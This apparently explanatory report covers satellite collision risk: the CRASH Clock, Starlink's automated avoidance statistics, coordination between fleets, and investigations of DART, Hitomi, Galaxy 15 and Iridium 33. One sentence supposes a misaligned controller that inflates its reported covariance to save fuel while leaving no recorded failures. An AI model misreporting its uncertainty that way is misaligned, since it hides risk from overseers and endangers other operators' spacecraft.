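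A storm of this kind therefore makes avoidance unreliable without disabling the satellites. Those that can still measure their own positions can hold their places in the constellation and so stay away from others in the same fleet. The clock does not account for this, so it is probably too pessimistic for such a storm. After an intense storm in 2003, operators lost track of their spacecraft for days, according to *'Crash Clock' reveals how soon satellite collisions would occur*. No collision followed, but only a few hundred satellites were working at the time.

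The great storm of 1859 was at least twice as intense as the one in 2024, and a repeat might take a week or more to subside. In 2018, a full week without any collision avoidance would have carried a 4% chance of a possible collision. With the clock at 2.5 days, the chance is 94%, or about half on the stricter clock. But Wineed Vattapally of the satellite operator SES thought even a storm like the one in 1859 was unlikely to knock out all satellites at once, as O'Callaghan (2025) reported in *Crash clock says satellites in orbit are three days from disaster*.

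**Faulty updates.** A bad update would normally affect only one operator's satellites, but SpaceX operates most of the satellites. In the first version of the paper, the expected time to a possible collision was 3.3 days for collisions involving a Starlink and 2.8 days for all objects, so Starlinks were involved in about 85% of the expected collisions. Samantha Lawler, a co-author, said in Scientific American's *The battle for the night sky* that the clock shows "how completely reliant we are on SpaceX, mostly".

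An operator can limit the danger from a faulty update by installing it on a small part of the fleet first and waiting to see how those satellites behave. If the fault shows up while only a tenth of the fleet has the update, the other satellites can steer around the failed ones. This precaution fails if the fault appears only after the whole fleet has the update, for example on a certain date. Onboard avoidance software would keep working if an update cut the link to the ground, but not if the update broke the avoidance software itself.

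**Cyberattacks.** The Space Review's *Debris with telemetry* argues that an attacker can leave satellites unable to dodge by blocking the operator's commands, which is generally easier than taking control of the satellites. Satellites in a large constellation share software and a command system, so a weakness in one usually affects all of them. The February 2022 attack on the KA-SAT network of the American company Viasat is a partial precedent, though it disabled customers' modems on the ground and produced no debris.

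The Space Review describes an invented attack in which 200 satellites at about 550 km stop obeying commands. The first collision comes within a day, and a cascade is under way within three days. This is much faster than the clock's arithmetic implies. Even if all 200 were in the shell used in the worked example, the average wait for a possible collision between two of them would be more than nine years, provided that other satellites kept avoiding them. If no other satellites avoided them, the average wait for a possible collision would still be over three months, and the chance of one on the first day would be about 1%. In the scenario the satellites also keep reporting their positions, which would help other operators avoid them. An attack would have to disable thousands of satellites to cause a first collision within days.

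Even a very destructive event would take time to reach that number. Petersen and colleagues assumed a one-megaton explosion 500 km above the South Atlantic, which would leave electrons trapped in the Earth's magnetic field. These electrons would damage satellites on each pass. About 3% of satellites would fail at once, 25% within a day, 78% within three days and 98% within a week. The clock would fall from about 250 days just after the explosion to about 4 days within two weeks.

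### After the first collision

The same study offers the most detailed estimate of what would happen next. It gives a 95% chance of at least one collision by day 15. On average, about 3 collisions would occur by then, 6 by day 30 and 19 by the end of the first year, compared with about one in a normal year. The rate would then drop sharply, with about 7 more collisions over the following nine years. Drag would bring down many of the dead satellites, and by the end of the second year the clock would have risen back to about 470 days.

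This is a surge of collisions, not the three-day cascade described in The Space Review. Thiele and colleagues likewise expect satellites to keep operating after a major collision, though at higher risk, and compare such a collision to the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. But Petersen and colleagues expect about 3,900 new fragments larger than 10 cm to remain in LEO after ten years.

Radiation damage is permanent, but an operator might repair a software fault or regain control after a cyberattack within hours or days. Recovery would end most of the danger from the satellites themselves, but not from fragments of any collision in the meantime. According to the article in Stuff, trackers typically need about 100 days to catalog half the debris from a collision. Until then, the recovered satellites could not dodge much of it.

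Gopalan and Honnappa (2026), in *Averting 'Gravity'*, modeled how a growing number of fragments could itself weaken avoidance. In their model, each satellite can process only so many conjunctions at a time, and the chance that it fails to avoid a given one is

α + (1 − α) × q / (q + Q).

Here α is the failure rate when there are few fragments, q is the number of fragments, and Q measures the capacity of the avoidance system. If α is 5%, the failure rate rises to about 53% when q equals Q. As a result, the same launch rate can lead to either of two stable states, one with little debris and one with a lot. A shell that has tipped into the high-debris state does not return when launches fall back to their earlier level. In the paper's example, operators would have to cut launches to 26% below the tipping point to bring the shell back.

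More reliable avoidance raises the tipping point, so the shell can sustain a higher launch rate, but it also makes recovery harder. When the basic failure rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, the cut needed for recovery grows from 26% to 39%. The model is deliberately simple, with a single shell and collisions only with fragments, and its numbers are illustrative. It is not known how many fragments would overwhelm a real avoidance system.

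### Drifting and wrongly steered satellites

The CRASH Clock and the study of the nuclear explosion both assume that a satellite stops steering when its operator loses control, then drifts on a path that does not depend on where the other satellites are. Any one satellite is unlikely to hit anything on a given day, so a collision is likely to happen soon only if there are thousands of them.

Satellites that keep thrusting toward a wrong target are a different problem, though the clock's formula can be applied to one simple case. Suppose a wrong setting sends all 3,600 satellites from the 30 km shell into a band 3 km thick. The volume falls tenfold and the rate of possible collisions rises tenfold, to almost one a day. But if the setting sends them down into the atmosphere instead, the danger in orbit soon disappears. So the clock can be far too long or far too short, depending on where the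 software sends the satellites.

Continued thrust also causes much larger errors in other operators' forecasts than a single small burn does. An electric thruster might accelerate a satellite by 0.1 millimeters per second every second. After a day of such thrust in the direction of travel, the satellite is about 16 km higher and more than 1,000 km from where a forecast without thrust would place it. Other operators would need new tracking data every few hours and might have to dodge the same satellite repeatedly.

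The formula assumes that the two paths are independent, so it fails if the software steers a satellite toward a particular object. A satellite that corrects its course can make each pass closer than the last, instead of having the same small, random chance of a hit each time. The danger then depends on how accurately the satellite can locate the object, how much fuel it has and whether the object can move away. The number of satellites in the shell hardly matters, because a single one could be enough to cause a collision.

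Shutting off the thrusters of one such satellite would make it much safer, because it would become an ordinary drifting object with about a 5 in 100,000 chance per day of a possible collision. But sending the same command to an entire large fleet would create the situation that the CRASH Clock measures.

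## Operating records of automated collision avoidance

Operating records cover periods when collision avoidance works as usual, whereas the CRASH Clock estimates what would follow if satellites stopped avoiding each other. The largest record comes from SpaceX, which reports to the FCC twice a year. In the six months to 31 May 2026, its Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance maneuvers, an average of one every 76 seconds.

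### How a Starlink satellite decides

A US Space Force squadron compares operators' ephemerides with its catalog every eight hours. For each close approach, it sends the operator a conjunction data message, a file with the predicted positions, speeds and covariances of both objects. *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* (Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, 2023), a paper by NASA, SpaceX and contractor engineers, describes how Starlink builds on this service. The squadron searches a large volume around each satellite, so its messages together form a map of everything near the satellite's path. SpaceX uploads this map to the satellite, which can then check a new path without contacting the ground.

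About every ten minutes, the onboard software recalculates the satellite's position and projects its path 48 hours ahead. Each satellite must stay in a small box relative to its neighbors, and the software plans a burn if the satellite is about to leave it. The software then checks the planned path against the map. If the probability of collision (Pc) is too high on any approach, it alters the path and checks again until it finds one within the limit. Only the collision-avoidance software can change routine plans for the next 12 hours, or for the next three hours if the satellite is climbing or descending. The satellite sends the final plan to the ground at the next opportunity. A burn sometimes creates a new conjunction further ahead, and the satellite then makes another burn.

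SpaceX has gradually reduced human involvement. In 2019, ground controllers double-checked the satellites' decisions, according to The Space Review. By August 2021, SpaceX was telling the FCC that satellites planned avoidance maneuvers without human input but under human oversight, The Space Review later reported. Engineers still choose the limit, and the software only searches for a path that stays within it. Hejduk and colleagues describe no neural network in this process, so Starlink's record is weak evidence about how learned control would perform.

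### Maneuvers and near misses

SpaceX (2026) reported the latest figures to the FCC on 1 July. First-generation satellites made 65,137 of the maneuvers, about 36 per satellite a year, and second-generation satellites made 142,015, about 46 per satellite a year. A Starlink moves when Pc exceeds 3 in 10 million, while most operators wait until it exceeds 1 in 10,000. SpaceX's rules on predicted miss distance also trigger some burns. In the earlier solar-storm example, the Pc threshold alone would make a Starlink dodge objects predicted to pass within about 7 km. A threshold of 1 in 30 million, which is sometimes given for Starlink, would raise that distance to 10 km.

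The number of avoidance maneuvers by Starlink satellites grew about seventyfold in four and a half years. SpaceNews reported just over 2,000 for the six months to May 2021, or one or two per satellite. *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit* (2026) reports 6,873 for the same period a year later, more than 1,700 of them caused by debris from Russia's 2021 anti-satellite test. Pultarova (2026) reported 148,696 for the six months to November 2025 in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. Over this period SpaceX launched thousands of satellites, other operators added traffic, and SpaceX lowered the collision probability at which its satellites maneuver. The lower threshold alone would have raised the total, even if orbits had become no more dangerous.

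A maneuver is therefore very different from a near miss. If every one of the 207,152 burns had answered a risk of exactly 3 in 10 million, together they would have prevented

207,152 × 0.0000003 ≈ 0.06 collisions.

At that level of risk, preventing one collision takes more than three million burns, so nearly every burn avoids an object that would have missed anyway.

The true number of prevented collisions is probably higher, because many burns avoid larger risks. *CAMmary* (2025), a review of methods for planning avoidance maneuvers, gives about 12 maneuvers per satellite a year for an earlier Starlink threshold of 1 in 100,000. SpaceX's rates for 2026 imply a fleet of about 9,800 satellites. If each satellite still encounters risks above 1 in 100,000 twelve times a year, the burns to avoid them prevented at least 0.6 collisions in the half-year. SpaceX reports only the number of burns,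 but it could settle the question by publishing the sum of the collision probabilities calculated before each one.

A CRASH Clock of a few days implies dozens of possible collisions over the same period, but these include collisions between drifting Starlink satellites, which normally stay apart by keeping to their station-keeping boxes.

Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, told Pultarova that satellites are often "dodging ghosts", which wastes fuel and shortens their lives. Satellites do often dodge objects that would have missed them, but the fuel this uses depends on the size of the burns. At 1 cm/s each, 42 burns a year add up to 0.42 m/s, about enough to raise the orbit by 800 m. A satellite that has little fuel, or that must interrupt its work for each burn, would have more reason to wait.

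Lewis, whose model of constellation sizes assumes nearly perfect avoidance, worries about the collision risk that remains after each burn. He told Pultarova that this risk is typically about one in a million, and that Starlink could pass a million burns in total by June 2027. At that rate, a million burns would lead to one expected collision, or a 63% chance of at least one. His estimate looks too high for current operations, since SpaceX now moves satellites when the risk reaches 3 in 10 million. If each burn left that much risk, the chance of at least one collision over a million burns would be 26%. Either figure supports Lewis's main point that a large enough fleet can have a collision even if it follows its rules every time.

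### The cases in which risk stayed high

The FCC also asks SpaceX to list each case in which a satellite failed to reduce a risk to its target level. SpaceX listed 22 such cases for the half-year, six for the first generation and 16 for the second.

| Cause given by SpaceX | Cases | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking | 12 | Five involved one object, the retired NASA science satellite RBSP A |
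| Newly launched objects | 5 | Three came from one Chinese launch in December 2025 |
| Outage of a data service | 3 | Conjunction messages arrived too late |
| Poor or missing operator forecast | 2 | One satellite had an inaccurate ephemeris, and one Russian satellite had none |

RBSP A follows an elongated orbit and has long booms, and radars track it poorly. New satellites cause trouble because mandatory launch screening ends before the Space Force has cataloged what the rocket released, leaving a gap of a day to several weeks. The Chinese launch, on CAS Space's Kinetica 1 rocket, led to a public dispute. Nicolls wrote that one of its satellites had passed 200 m from a Starlink at 560 km altitude without any coordination, according to *Spacecraft from Chinese launch nearly slammed into Starlink satellite, SpaceX says*. CAS Space replied that the approach happened two days after launch,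 beyond the period that launch screening normally covers.

The outage at Space-Track, the website the Space Force uses to distribute its messages, caused only three failures because it was brief, but it affected both generations of Starlink at once. A longer outage could leave every satellite relying on outdated positions for other objects, and onboard autonomy would then offer little protection.

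Twenty-two failures against 207,152 maneuvers is about one failure per 9,400 maneuvers. In Lewis's equation, that rate raises the remaining risk only from 1% to 1.01%, so his assumption of perfect avoidance looks reasonable for Starlink. This comparison assumes that the list of failures is complete and that the failures were no more dangerous than the average conjunction. Nobody outside SpaceX can check the second assumption, because the company didn't publish the Pc or the miss distance for any of the 22.

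SpaceX blames none of the cases on its satellites' decisions. That may be correct, but whether a case counts as bad data or a bad decision depends partly on how those terms are defined. SpaceX says that in five of the first-generation cases, predictions were too inconsistent or came too late to trigger a maneuver. Engineers decided how consistent a prediction has to be before a satellite moves, and under a different rule the satellite might have moved in some of those cases.

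Errors in the risk estimate are harder to find in such a list. If a fault made the software underestimate Pc, the satellite would make fewer burns, and the conjunctions it ignored would not count as failures. The misaligned controller that inflates its own covariance to save fuel would also have no recorded failures. Starlink's low threshold makes this difficult, though. With a combined radius of 10 m, a controller would have to report an uncertainty of about 13 km to bring Pc below 3 in 10 million for a close pass, and an operator would probably notice. An uncertainty of less than 1 km is enough to bring Pc below the customary threshold.

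Outsiders can check part of the record using public orbit data. *Starlink Constellation* (2026) identifies movements in five Starlink shells and compares them with published conjunction reports. About 75% of the movements, an average of 197 a day, occurred within a day of a conjunction above SpaceX's threshold. Some of these matches must be coincidences, since conjunctions at that level are common. The result supports SpaceX's description of why its satellites move, but not its total, which comes to about 1,140 a day for the whole fleet.

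SpaceX points out that few other operators have to publish comparable figures. Its own record is unusually detailed, but without others to compare it with, readers cannot tell whether one failure in 9,400 is good or ordinary. The record also covers only the conditions of those six months, which included no lasting loss of the whole avoidance system, so it cannot show how the software would behave during one.

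### When both satellites can move

Two working satellites can cancel out each other's avoidance maneuvers. Suppose both will arrive at almost the same moment at the point where their paths cross, and each makes a 1 cm/s burn 12 hours beforehand to arrive later. Each falls 1.3 km behind schedule and reaches the crossing about 0.17 seconds late. The gap between them is unchanged, so both have used fuel without reducing the risk of collision.

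Agreeing that only one side will move does not fully solve the problem, because the other side may make a routine burn that invalidates the forecast. NASA and SpaceX therefore agreed that SpaceX would make all the avoidance maneuvers, while NASA would announce its own maneuvers at least 24 hours ahead and then keep to the announced path. Hejduk and colleagues consider this workable for satellites that people control from the ground. It does not work for two automated fleets. Screening runs only every eight hours, so Newman and Hejduk (2024), in *Automating Maneuvers*, advise operators to allow 16 hours in case a plan misses one round. Software that can change its plans 12 hours or less before an encounter may act before the other fleet receives the new plan.

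For satellites passing through its shells, SpaceX usually divides responsibility by time. The passing satellite moves early if it needs to, and the Starlink takes over as the encounter gets closer. The two should therefore never plan burns for the same period, and the Starlink can still act if the other operator's burn fails or falls short. SpaceX does most of the maneuvering. Outside such agreements, other satellites moved for Starlinks fewer than 20 times in the half-year. One Chinese satellite, Tiantie Keji, caused 1,809 Starlink maneuvers, about ten a day. The ten objects that caused the most maneuvers were all satellites rather than debris, and four of them belonged to the company Satellogic.

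Automated collision avoidance depends on knowing where other satellites will go. SpaceX complains that many operators do not share their planned maneuvers, though military operators have an obvious reason for secrecy. Starlink satellites encountered about 650 other maneuvering satellites in 2026, and only about half of their operators shared forecasts, according to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026). Over six months, SpaceX counted about 164,000 close approaches within four hours of another satellite's unannounced maneuver. At a congress in Turkey, Nicolls showed a chart on which Chinese and Russian organizations stood out for withholding forecasts, but some American, European and Japanese organizations also withheld them, as Sayers (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle*.

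Shared forecasts can also be wrong. SpaceX has received some that predicted satellites in stable circular orbits would hit the ground, and others with covariances far too small for the real errors. A covariance that is too small can be worse than none, because it can make a dangerous approach look safe.

SpaceX's *Stargaze*, which announces the company's tracking system of the same name, describes a close approach in late 2025 between a Starlink and another operator's satellite. The two were due to pass about 9,000 m apart, but five hours before the encounter the other satellite maneuvered without notice, cutting the predicted miss distance to about 60 m. A burn of roughly 17 cm/s along its direction of travel would have been enough to cause this change. The Stargaze system, which tracks objects with about 30,000 star cameras on the Starlinks, detected the change, and within an hour the Starlink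 had planned an avoidance maneuver.

The timing only partly supports SpaceX's argument that a reaction requiring human approval might have come too late. With four hours left, a burn of about 2 cm/s would still shift the Starlink satellite by a kilometer, and a controller on duty could approve it in minutes. Screening every eight hours would have been a greater obstacle than human approval. Fast screening is no longer unique to SpaceX. In May 2025, the US government's civil traffic service began to offer results within minutes, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Space Commerce Highlights* (2025).

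**Aeolus.** The best-known dispute over Starlink's collision avoidance did not involve its automation. ESA's *Predicted near miss between Aeolus and Starlink 44* (2019) describes how ESA moved its Earth observation satellite Aeolus out of the way of Starlink 44 on 2 September 2019. Five days earlier, the probability of collision had been about 1 in 50,000, and the two operators had agreed by email that neither needed to move. The probability passed ESA's limit of 1 in 10,000 the next day and eventually rose to about 1 in 600. *ESA Urges Automated Satellite Collision Avoidance Systems After Aeolus/Starlink Maneuver* reports that SpaceX's operator did not see the later messages because of a bug in the company's paging system.

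SpaceX had switched off automated avoidance on Starlink 44 because at the time it used the system only on satellites in their operational orbits. Holger Krag, ESA's head of space safety, said nobody had done anything wrong but called negotiation by email archaic. The earlier exchange had still helped ESA plan a burn, because ESA knew from it that Starlink 44 would stay on its path.

Two years later, a OneWeb satellite climbing through the Starlink shell at 550 km received a warning that it would pass within about 60 m of a Starlink satellite, with a 1.3% chance of collision. According to SpaceNews, OneWeb's head of government affairs said that SpaceX had switched off the Starlink satellite's automated avoidance so that OneWeb could move safely. SpaceX told the FCC that its system remained fully functional and that the probability of collision never reached the threshold for a maneuver, according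 to The Independent's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX ‘close call’ crash suddenly becomes much more mysterious*. If both accounts were sincere, the companies expected the Starlink satellite to do different things. Such a misunderstanding is dangerous even if the actual chance of a collision was small.

### The Starling tests

NASA was sending four small satellites, called Starling, to almost the same altitude as Starlink, which gave it a chance to test two automated fleets together. According to SpaceNews, NASA raised Starling's planned orbit from 555 km to 565 km for safety and used the remaining conjunctions for the experiment.

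NASA and SpaceX designed a shared screening service that returns results in less than a minute. An operator can submit a path it is considering, one it will adopt if the screening finds no serious conjunction, or one it intends to follow regardless. For each serious conjunction, a shared board shows whether either operator has claimed or refused responsibility for moving. If one operator refuses, perhaps because its thrusters have failed, the other knows it has to act.

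The designers first considered letting the service reject any path that created a serious conjunction, but found that this would favor whoever had filed first and penalize operators who updated their forecasts often. They also doubted that countries would accept orders from a single authority. Hejduk and colleagues acknowledge that the voluntary board also has a loophole. If one operator has to commit itself 24 hours before an encounter and the other only 12, the second can wait until the first has moved.

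The team planned to test Starling on harmless conjunctions by lowering its threshold. People would monitor the process, able to stop it at any time, and would handle any serious conjunction by hand. The tests started late because one of the four satellites repeatedly had to restart its software. In March 2025 NASA announced that Starling had claimed responsibility for responding to a close approach with a Starlink satellite, then planned and carried out the maneuver itself.

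NASA's description of one resolved approach shows that the procedure can work when both operators cooperate, but NASA gave no success rate. The test was also mild because it involved only four satellites on the edge of a shell. Two fleets of thousands would produce far more conjunctions, and a burn that resolves one could create others. SpaceX also built and runs the screening service, so a fault there could affect other operators as well as its own fleet.

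### Software that advises people

ESA has taken a more gradual approach with CREAM, which it started in 2020 to automate the work around a collision warning. According to ESA's *CREAM* (2025), the ground-based prototype can assess conjunctions, design maneuvers and help operators negotiate. If they disagree, it could refer the case to a mediator. *Pilot use and expansion of decision support and coordination systems* (Gugeanu, 2026) describes one part that recommends maneuvers and another that works out which operator should move. The first uses machine learning to predict how a warning will change as new tracking data arrive, which could spare operators some unnecessary burns. The developers are testing CREAM partly in shadow operations, running it alongside the real process without letting it control the satellites, and ESA is preparing tests in orbit. CREAM does not yet have an operating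 record comparable to Starlink's, so nobody can tell which approach makes fewer mistakes.

According to Mashiku's *CARA Overview*, NASA's analysts assess conjunctions for about 100 uncrewed spacecraft. Newman and Hejduk explain that the analysts look beyond the probability of collision because the geometry of the encounter and the quality of the other object's tracking also matter, and a burn based on poor data can increase the danger. With so few spacecraft, people have time to consider these factors.

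If a controller spent ten minutes on each of Starlink's 1,140 maneuvers a day, the work would take 190 hours, or about 24 people working full eight-hour shifts. SpaceX could afford that, but people who approve a burn every ten minutes, nearly all of them to avoid objects that would have missed, would soon stop looking closely. A million Starmind satellites maneuvering at the same rate would need about 115,000 decisions a day. SpaceX could reduce the number by raising its threshold to 1 in 10,000, but it would then accept risks more than 300 times greater before moving a satellite. Automation makes the current, lower threshold practical, and that threshold helps keep crowded orbits usable.

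Oktenli (2026), in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver*, sees a drawback in this arrangement. A machine that moves a satellite whenever the collision probability passes a limit treats an estimate as an order. Engineers still judge whether to move, but they do so months or years earlier, when they choose the limit. Two encounters with the same collision probability can call for different actions if, for example, one involves a crewed spacecraft or old tracking data. Oktenli proposes giving machines less freedom when their data are poor, rather than having people approve every burn.

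Starlink's record addresses part of this criticism. When poor tracking dilutes Pc to 5 in 100,000, an operator using the customary threshold might leave its satellite in place, while a Starlink satellite would move. The lower threshold therefore makes the software more cautious when data are poor, as long as moving is the cautious choice. It may not be if the other satellite is also about to move, and the threshold provides no information about another fleet's plans.

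When SpaceX lowers its threshold, thousands of satellites start moving more often, and other operators, who had no part in the decision, have to work with forecasts that change more often. SpaceX reduces this burden considerably by publishing new forecasts every hour, but other fleets may not be as open. Oktenli warns that if two fleets both use rigid thresholds, a burn by one could prompt a burn by the other and create further conjunctions. It is impossible to tell from SpaceX's totals whether this already happens, because they do not include which burns led to others.

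So far SpaceX has avoided much of the problem by usually taking responsibility for moving. Amazon and the Chinese operator of Thousand Sails are now building large fleets too, and if two fleets both yield by default, both will move. Lewis suggests keeping constellations at separate altitudes, but notes that the first operator to fill an altitude would then shut everyone else out of it.

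## Investigations of spacecraft that failed or collided

SpaceX explains each failed avoidance maneuver in a line or two. An accident investigation can be much more detailed, because engineers who have the code and the telemetry (the data a spacecraft sends about its own condition) can often work out what the software calculated from minute to minute. In two of the best-documented accidents, those of NASA's DART and Japan's Hitomi, the software acted on wrong information.

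### DART

NASA launched DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology), a $110 million test spacecraft, on 15 April 2005. (A later NASA probe of the same name hit an asteroid.) DART was supposed to approach an old military communications satellite, MUBLCOM, and maneuver near it without help from the ground. Its designers gave it no way to receive commands, which they thought appropriate for a demonstration of autonomy. DART collided with MUBLCOM less than 11 hours into the mission.

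NASA withheld the full investigation report because of export rules but published a summary, *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*. DART's navigation software continually estimated its position and speed and compared the estimates with sensor readings. When the two differed too much, the software discarded its estimates and started again from the main GPS receiver's readings. That receiver's speed reading was wrong by 0.6 m/s, which adds up to a position error of about 100 m in three minutes. The new estimate soon differed too much from the measured positions, and the software reset itself again, about every three minutes throughout the mission.

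The team had known about the receiver's error but never installed the fix, because most members thought the software did not use the speed reading. Their simulations assumed a perfect receiver and so did not reveal the problem. Shortly before launch, engineers had also lowered the gain, which controls how strongly each new measurement corrects the estimate, and under schedule pressure they did not test the change properly. The investigators later showed that the original gain would have stopped the repeated resets.

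The thrusters kept firing to correct a path that the software had miscalculated. Controllers saw the fuel running down but could do nothing about it.

A laser sensor was supposed to take over near the target and measure its distance as well as its direction. The software would switch on the distance measurement only if DART flew through an imaginary sphere 6.3 m in radius, 200 m behind MUBLCOM. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 m. From then on it had increasingly accurate data on MUBLCOM's direction but no reliable data on its distance, so it steered straight at the satellite.

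DART's collision-avoidance software activated 83 seconds before impact. At the final closing speed of 1.5 m/s, DART would have been about 125 m from MUBLCOM. But the software used the same position estimate as the guidance system. At impact, this estimate put DART 130 m from MUBLCOM and moving away at 0.3 m/s.

The low speed prevented serious damage. At 1.5 m/s, a kilogram has about one joule of kinetic energy, compared with 50 million joules at the 10 km/s typical of collisions in LEO. MUBLCOM returned to service after an automatic reset. DART's software had also overestimated its fuel use, so the spacecraft then retired as programmed with about 30% of its fuel left.

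Scott Croomes, who led the investigation, told reporters that there was "not one single cause" and that removing any of several errors would have prevented the accident, according to *A Wealth of Errors Led to DART Spacecraft's Failure, Chief Investigator Says* (2006). His board recommended that future spacecraft of this type carry a collision-avoidance sensor completely independent of the main navigation sensors. It also criticized the pre-launch failure analysis, which covered navigation components that stopped working but not ones that kept working badly. A command link might have helped, since controllers had noticed navigation problems hours before the collision. They would have had to call off the approach because of those problems, as nobody on the ground knew at the time that DART had hit anything.

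### Hitomi

Hitomi was a 2.7-tonne X-ray telescope orbiting at about 575 km. It measured its rotation with gyroscopes and corrected their slow drift with a star tracker, a camera that works out a spacecraft's orientation from the stars. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), by the Japanese space agency JAXA, reconstructs what happened after the telescope turned toward a new target on 26 March 2016.

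| Time in Japan | What the software calculated | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| About 04:10 | The telescope was rotating at 21.7 degrees an hour | It was not rotating |
| From about 04:14 | The star tracker was wrong | The star tracker was right, and the telescope had begun to turn |
| 05:49 to 10:04 | The solar panels faced the Sun | The panels were turning away from it |
| About 10:06 to 10:10 | The thrusters had to stop the rotation | The thrusters made it faster |
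| About 10:40 | No data | The telescope broke up |

After each turn, the software gave extra weight to the star tracker's first readings so that observations could resume sooner. This briefly made its estimate of the gyroscopes' error too large, until further readings corrected it. On 26 March the star tracker dropped out before providing those further readings, and the estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees an hour. The software tried to cancel this nonexistent rotation with the reaction wheels, heavy wheels inside the telescope that turn it when they change speed, and so started the telescope rotating.

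The star tracker recovered about four minutes later. By then the calculated orientation was wrong by about 1.4 degrees, and the software was set to ignore the star tracker if its reading differed from the calculated orientation by more than 1 degree. This rule protected observations from stray bad readings, but here it made the software ignore the only sensor that could have corrected the error.

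A separate Sun sensor could have revealed the problem. Engineers had left it out of the automatic fault check because its accurate field of view was too narrow for the telescope's normal range of angles, and they feared it would cause needless interruptions. The check used the calculated orientation instead, so, as on DART, the safety system relied on the same faulty estimate as the system it was supposed to protect.

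The designers relied on controllers to notice if the software kept rejecting the star tracker. Data from three ground contacts over the next six hours showed the wrong orientation, and data from two of those contacts also showed low power. JAXA found that nobody had properly communicated the procedure for such a case.

Meanwhile the reaction wheels were approaching their maximum speed. Magnetic coils normally slow them down, but the coils could not work properly because the spacecraft was in the wrong orientation. A few minutes after the last ground contact, the wheels reached their limit and the software switched to an emergency mode that uses thrusters to stop the rotation and find the Sun.

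This was a sensible response, but the thruster settings were wrong. Controllers had uploaded new settings on 28 February, after the telescope extended a long boom that changed its balance. An operator at a support company had copied numbers from one software tool to another without knowing that negative values had to be changed to positive. The tools had no manual. The operator asked a colleague to run a simulation but did not explain that the new settings needed checking, and JAXA ordered the upload without confirming that anyone had checked them.

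With the wrong signs, thrusters that should have slowed the rotation sped it up. JAXA estimates that the boom would tear off at about 125 degrees a second and the solar panels at 150. The rotation therefore became some 20,000 times faster in about half an hour. The US military tracked 11 objects, and JAXA gave up trying to recover the telescope, which had cost $273 million according to Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?*

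A fault check that used the Sun sensor would probably have caught the rotation in time. Simulating the new thruster settings would have exposed the second error. With correct settings, the emergency mode should have left the telescope turning slowly with its solar panels facing the Sun. JAXA attributed both mistakes partly to the project setting detailed requirements for observing but few for safety.

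### Galaxy 15

Galaxy 15, an Intelsat television satellite in GEO, stopped responding to commands at 09:48 UTC on 5 April 2010, according to *Space Weather Conditions at the Time of the Galaxy 15 Spacecraft Anomaly* (Denig, Green and colleagues, 2010). It kept its antennas pointed at the Earth and continued to transmit as it drifted east among other satellites.

Intelsat said a collision involving Galaxy 15 was never likely, according to *Build-up of static electricity turned satellite into zombie* (Clark, 2011). The main danger was that the satellite would interfere with its neighbors' broadcasts. Intelsat and other operators worked together to manage 15 close passes, with little or no disruption.

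Intelsat, the manufacturer Orbital Sciences and the nonprofit Aerospace Corporation investigated the Galaxy 15 failure. Advanced Television's *Galaxy 15 set to re-earn its keep* (2011) reports that they narrowed about 120 possible causes to two faults in the satellite's built-in software. A discharge of static electricity had probably triggered the fault. *Software Glitch Blamed for Turning Satellite Into Space Zombie* reports that the investigators ruled out a solar flare, but that the exact cause of the discharge may never be known.

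Galaxy 15 recovered because its reaction wheels, like Hitomi's, reached their limit. The satellite then lost its orientation, its solar panels stopped producing power and its batteries ran down. This led to a reset, after which it accepted commands again. Clark dates the reset to 17 December, while the Secure World Foundation (2011), a group that works on space sustainability, told a United Nations committee that it happened on 23 December.

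Before the recovery, Intelsat sent Galaxy 15's sister satellites new software designed to keep a satellite responsive after a discharge and to switch off its transmitters after 21 days without commands. Galaxy 15 had kept transmitting for more than eight months. An automatic timer would have ended most of the interference, so in this respect the satellite had too little autonomy.

Intelsat lost control of Galaxy 15 again on 10 August 2022, this time possibly because of a geomagnetic storm, according to Advanced Television's *Intelsat's Galaxy 15 now drifting* (2022). The satellite, then almost 17 years old, again drifted past other operators' positions.

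### Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251

In 2009, the working satellite Iridium 33 collided with the dead satellite Cosmos 2251. Iridium 33's operator and the US military each had information that the other needed. Iridium 33 had executed its commands correctly, and neither software nor hardware caused the collision.

*Subsequent Assessment of the Collision between Iridium 33 and COSMOS 2251*, by Ryan Shepperd of Iridium, gives the most detailed reconstruction. According to the paper, Iridium 33 made two tiny burns eight to ten hours before the collision to hold its position relative to neighboring satellites. The burns changed its speed by a total of about 4 mm/s and raised its orbit by 8.3 m, enough to move a satellite about 400 m along its path by the time of the collision.

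The US military had an accurate catalog but did not know about Iridium's planned burns. Its data from the day before put the satellites about 230 m apart at their closest, and adding the burns reduces this to 62 m. Iridium had no access to the accurate catalog and no established way to send the military its plans.

Iridium could use only the less accurate public orbit data. The website CelesTrak screened these data for close approaches. Its last report before the collision predicted a miss of 584 m, which ranked 152nd among the approaches it listed, according to CelesTrak's *Iridium 33/Cosmos 2251 Collision* (2009). Over the preceding week, the predicted miss had ranged from 117 m to 1.8 km. Iridium's fleet had more than 1,000 predicted approaches within 5 km every week, so there was no good reason to single this one out.

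Shepperd later calculated the probability of collision from archived data. The last row of the table uses a larger covariance, which Iridium based on the errors in its past forecasts.

| Data | 7 February | 9 February, before the burns | 10 February, after the burns |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military only | Practically zero | Practically zero | 5 in 10,000 |
| Combined, with Iridium's original covariance | 1 in 90 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 7.4% |
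| Combined, with the larger covariance | 2.5 in 10,000 | 3.3% | 7.8% |

Sharing data was only part of the solution. Three days before the collision, a more realistic covariance, which describes the uncertainty in an orbit, raised the calculated risk by a factor of about 20 million. The military's figure for 10 February also depends on knowing about the burns, because analysts had to discard measurements taken before them.

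Shepperd estimates that Iridium 33 could still have made an avoidance burn at 15:45 UTC, 71 minutes before the collision. A burn of 1 cm/s would have moved the satellite by more than 100 m.

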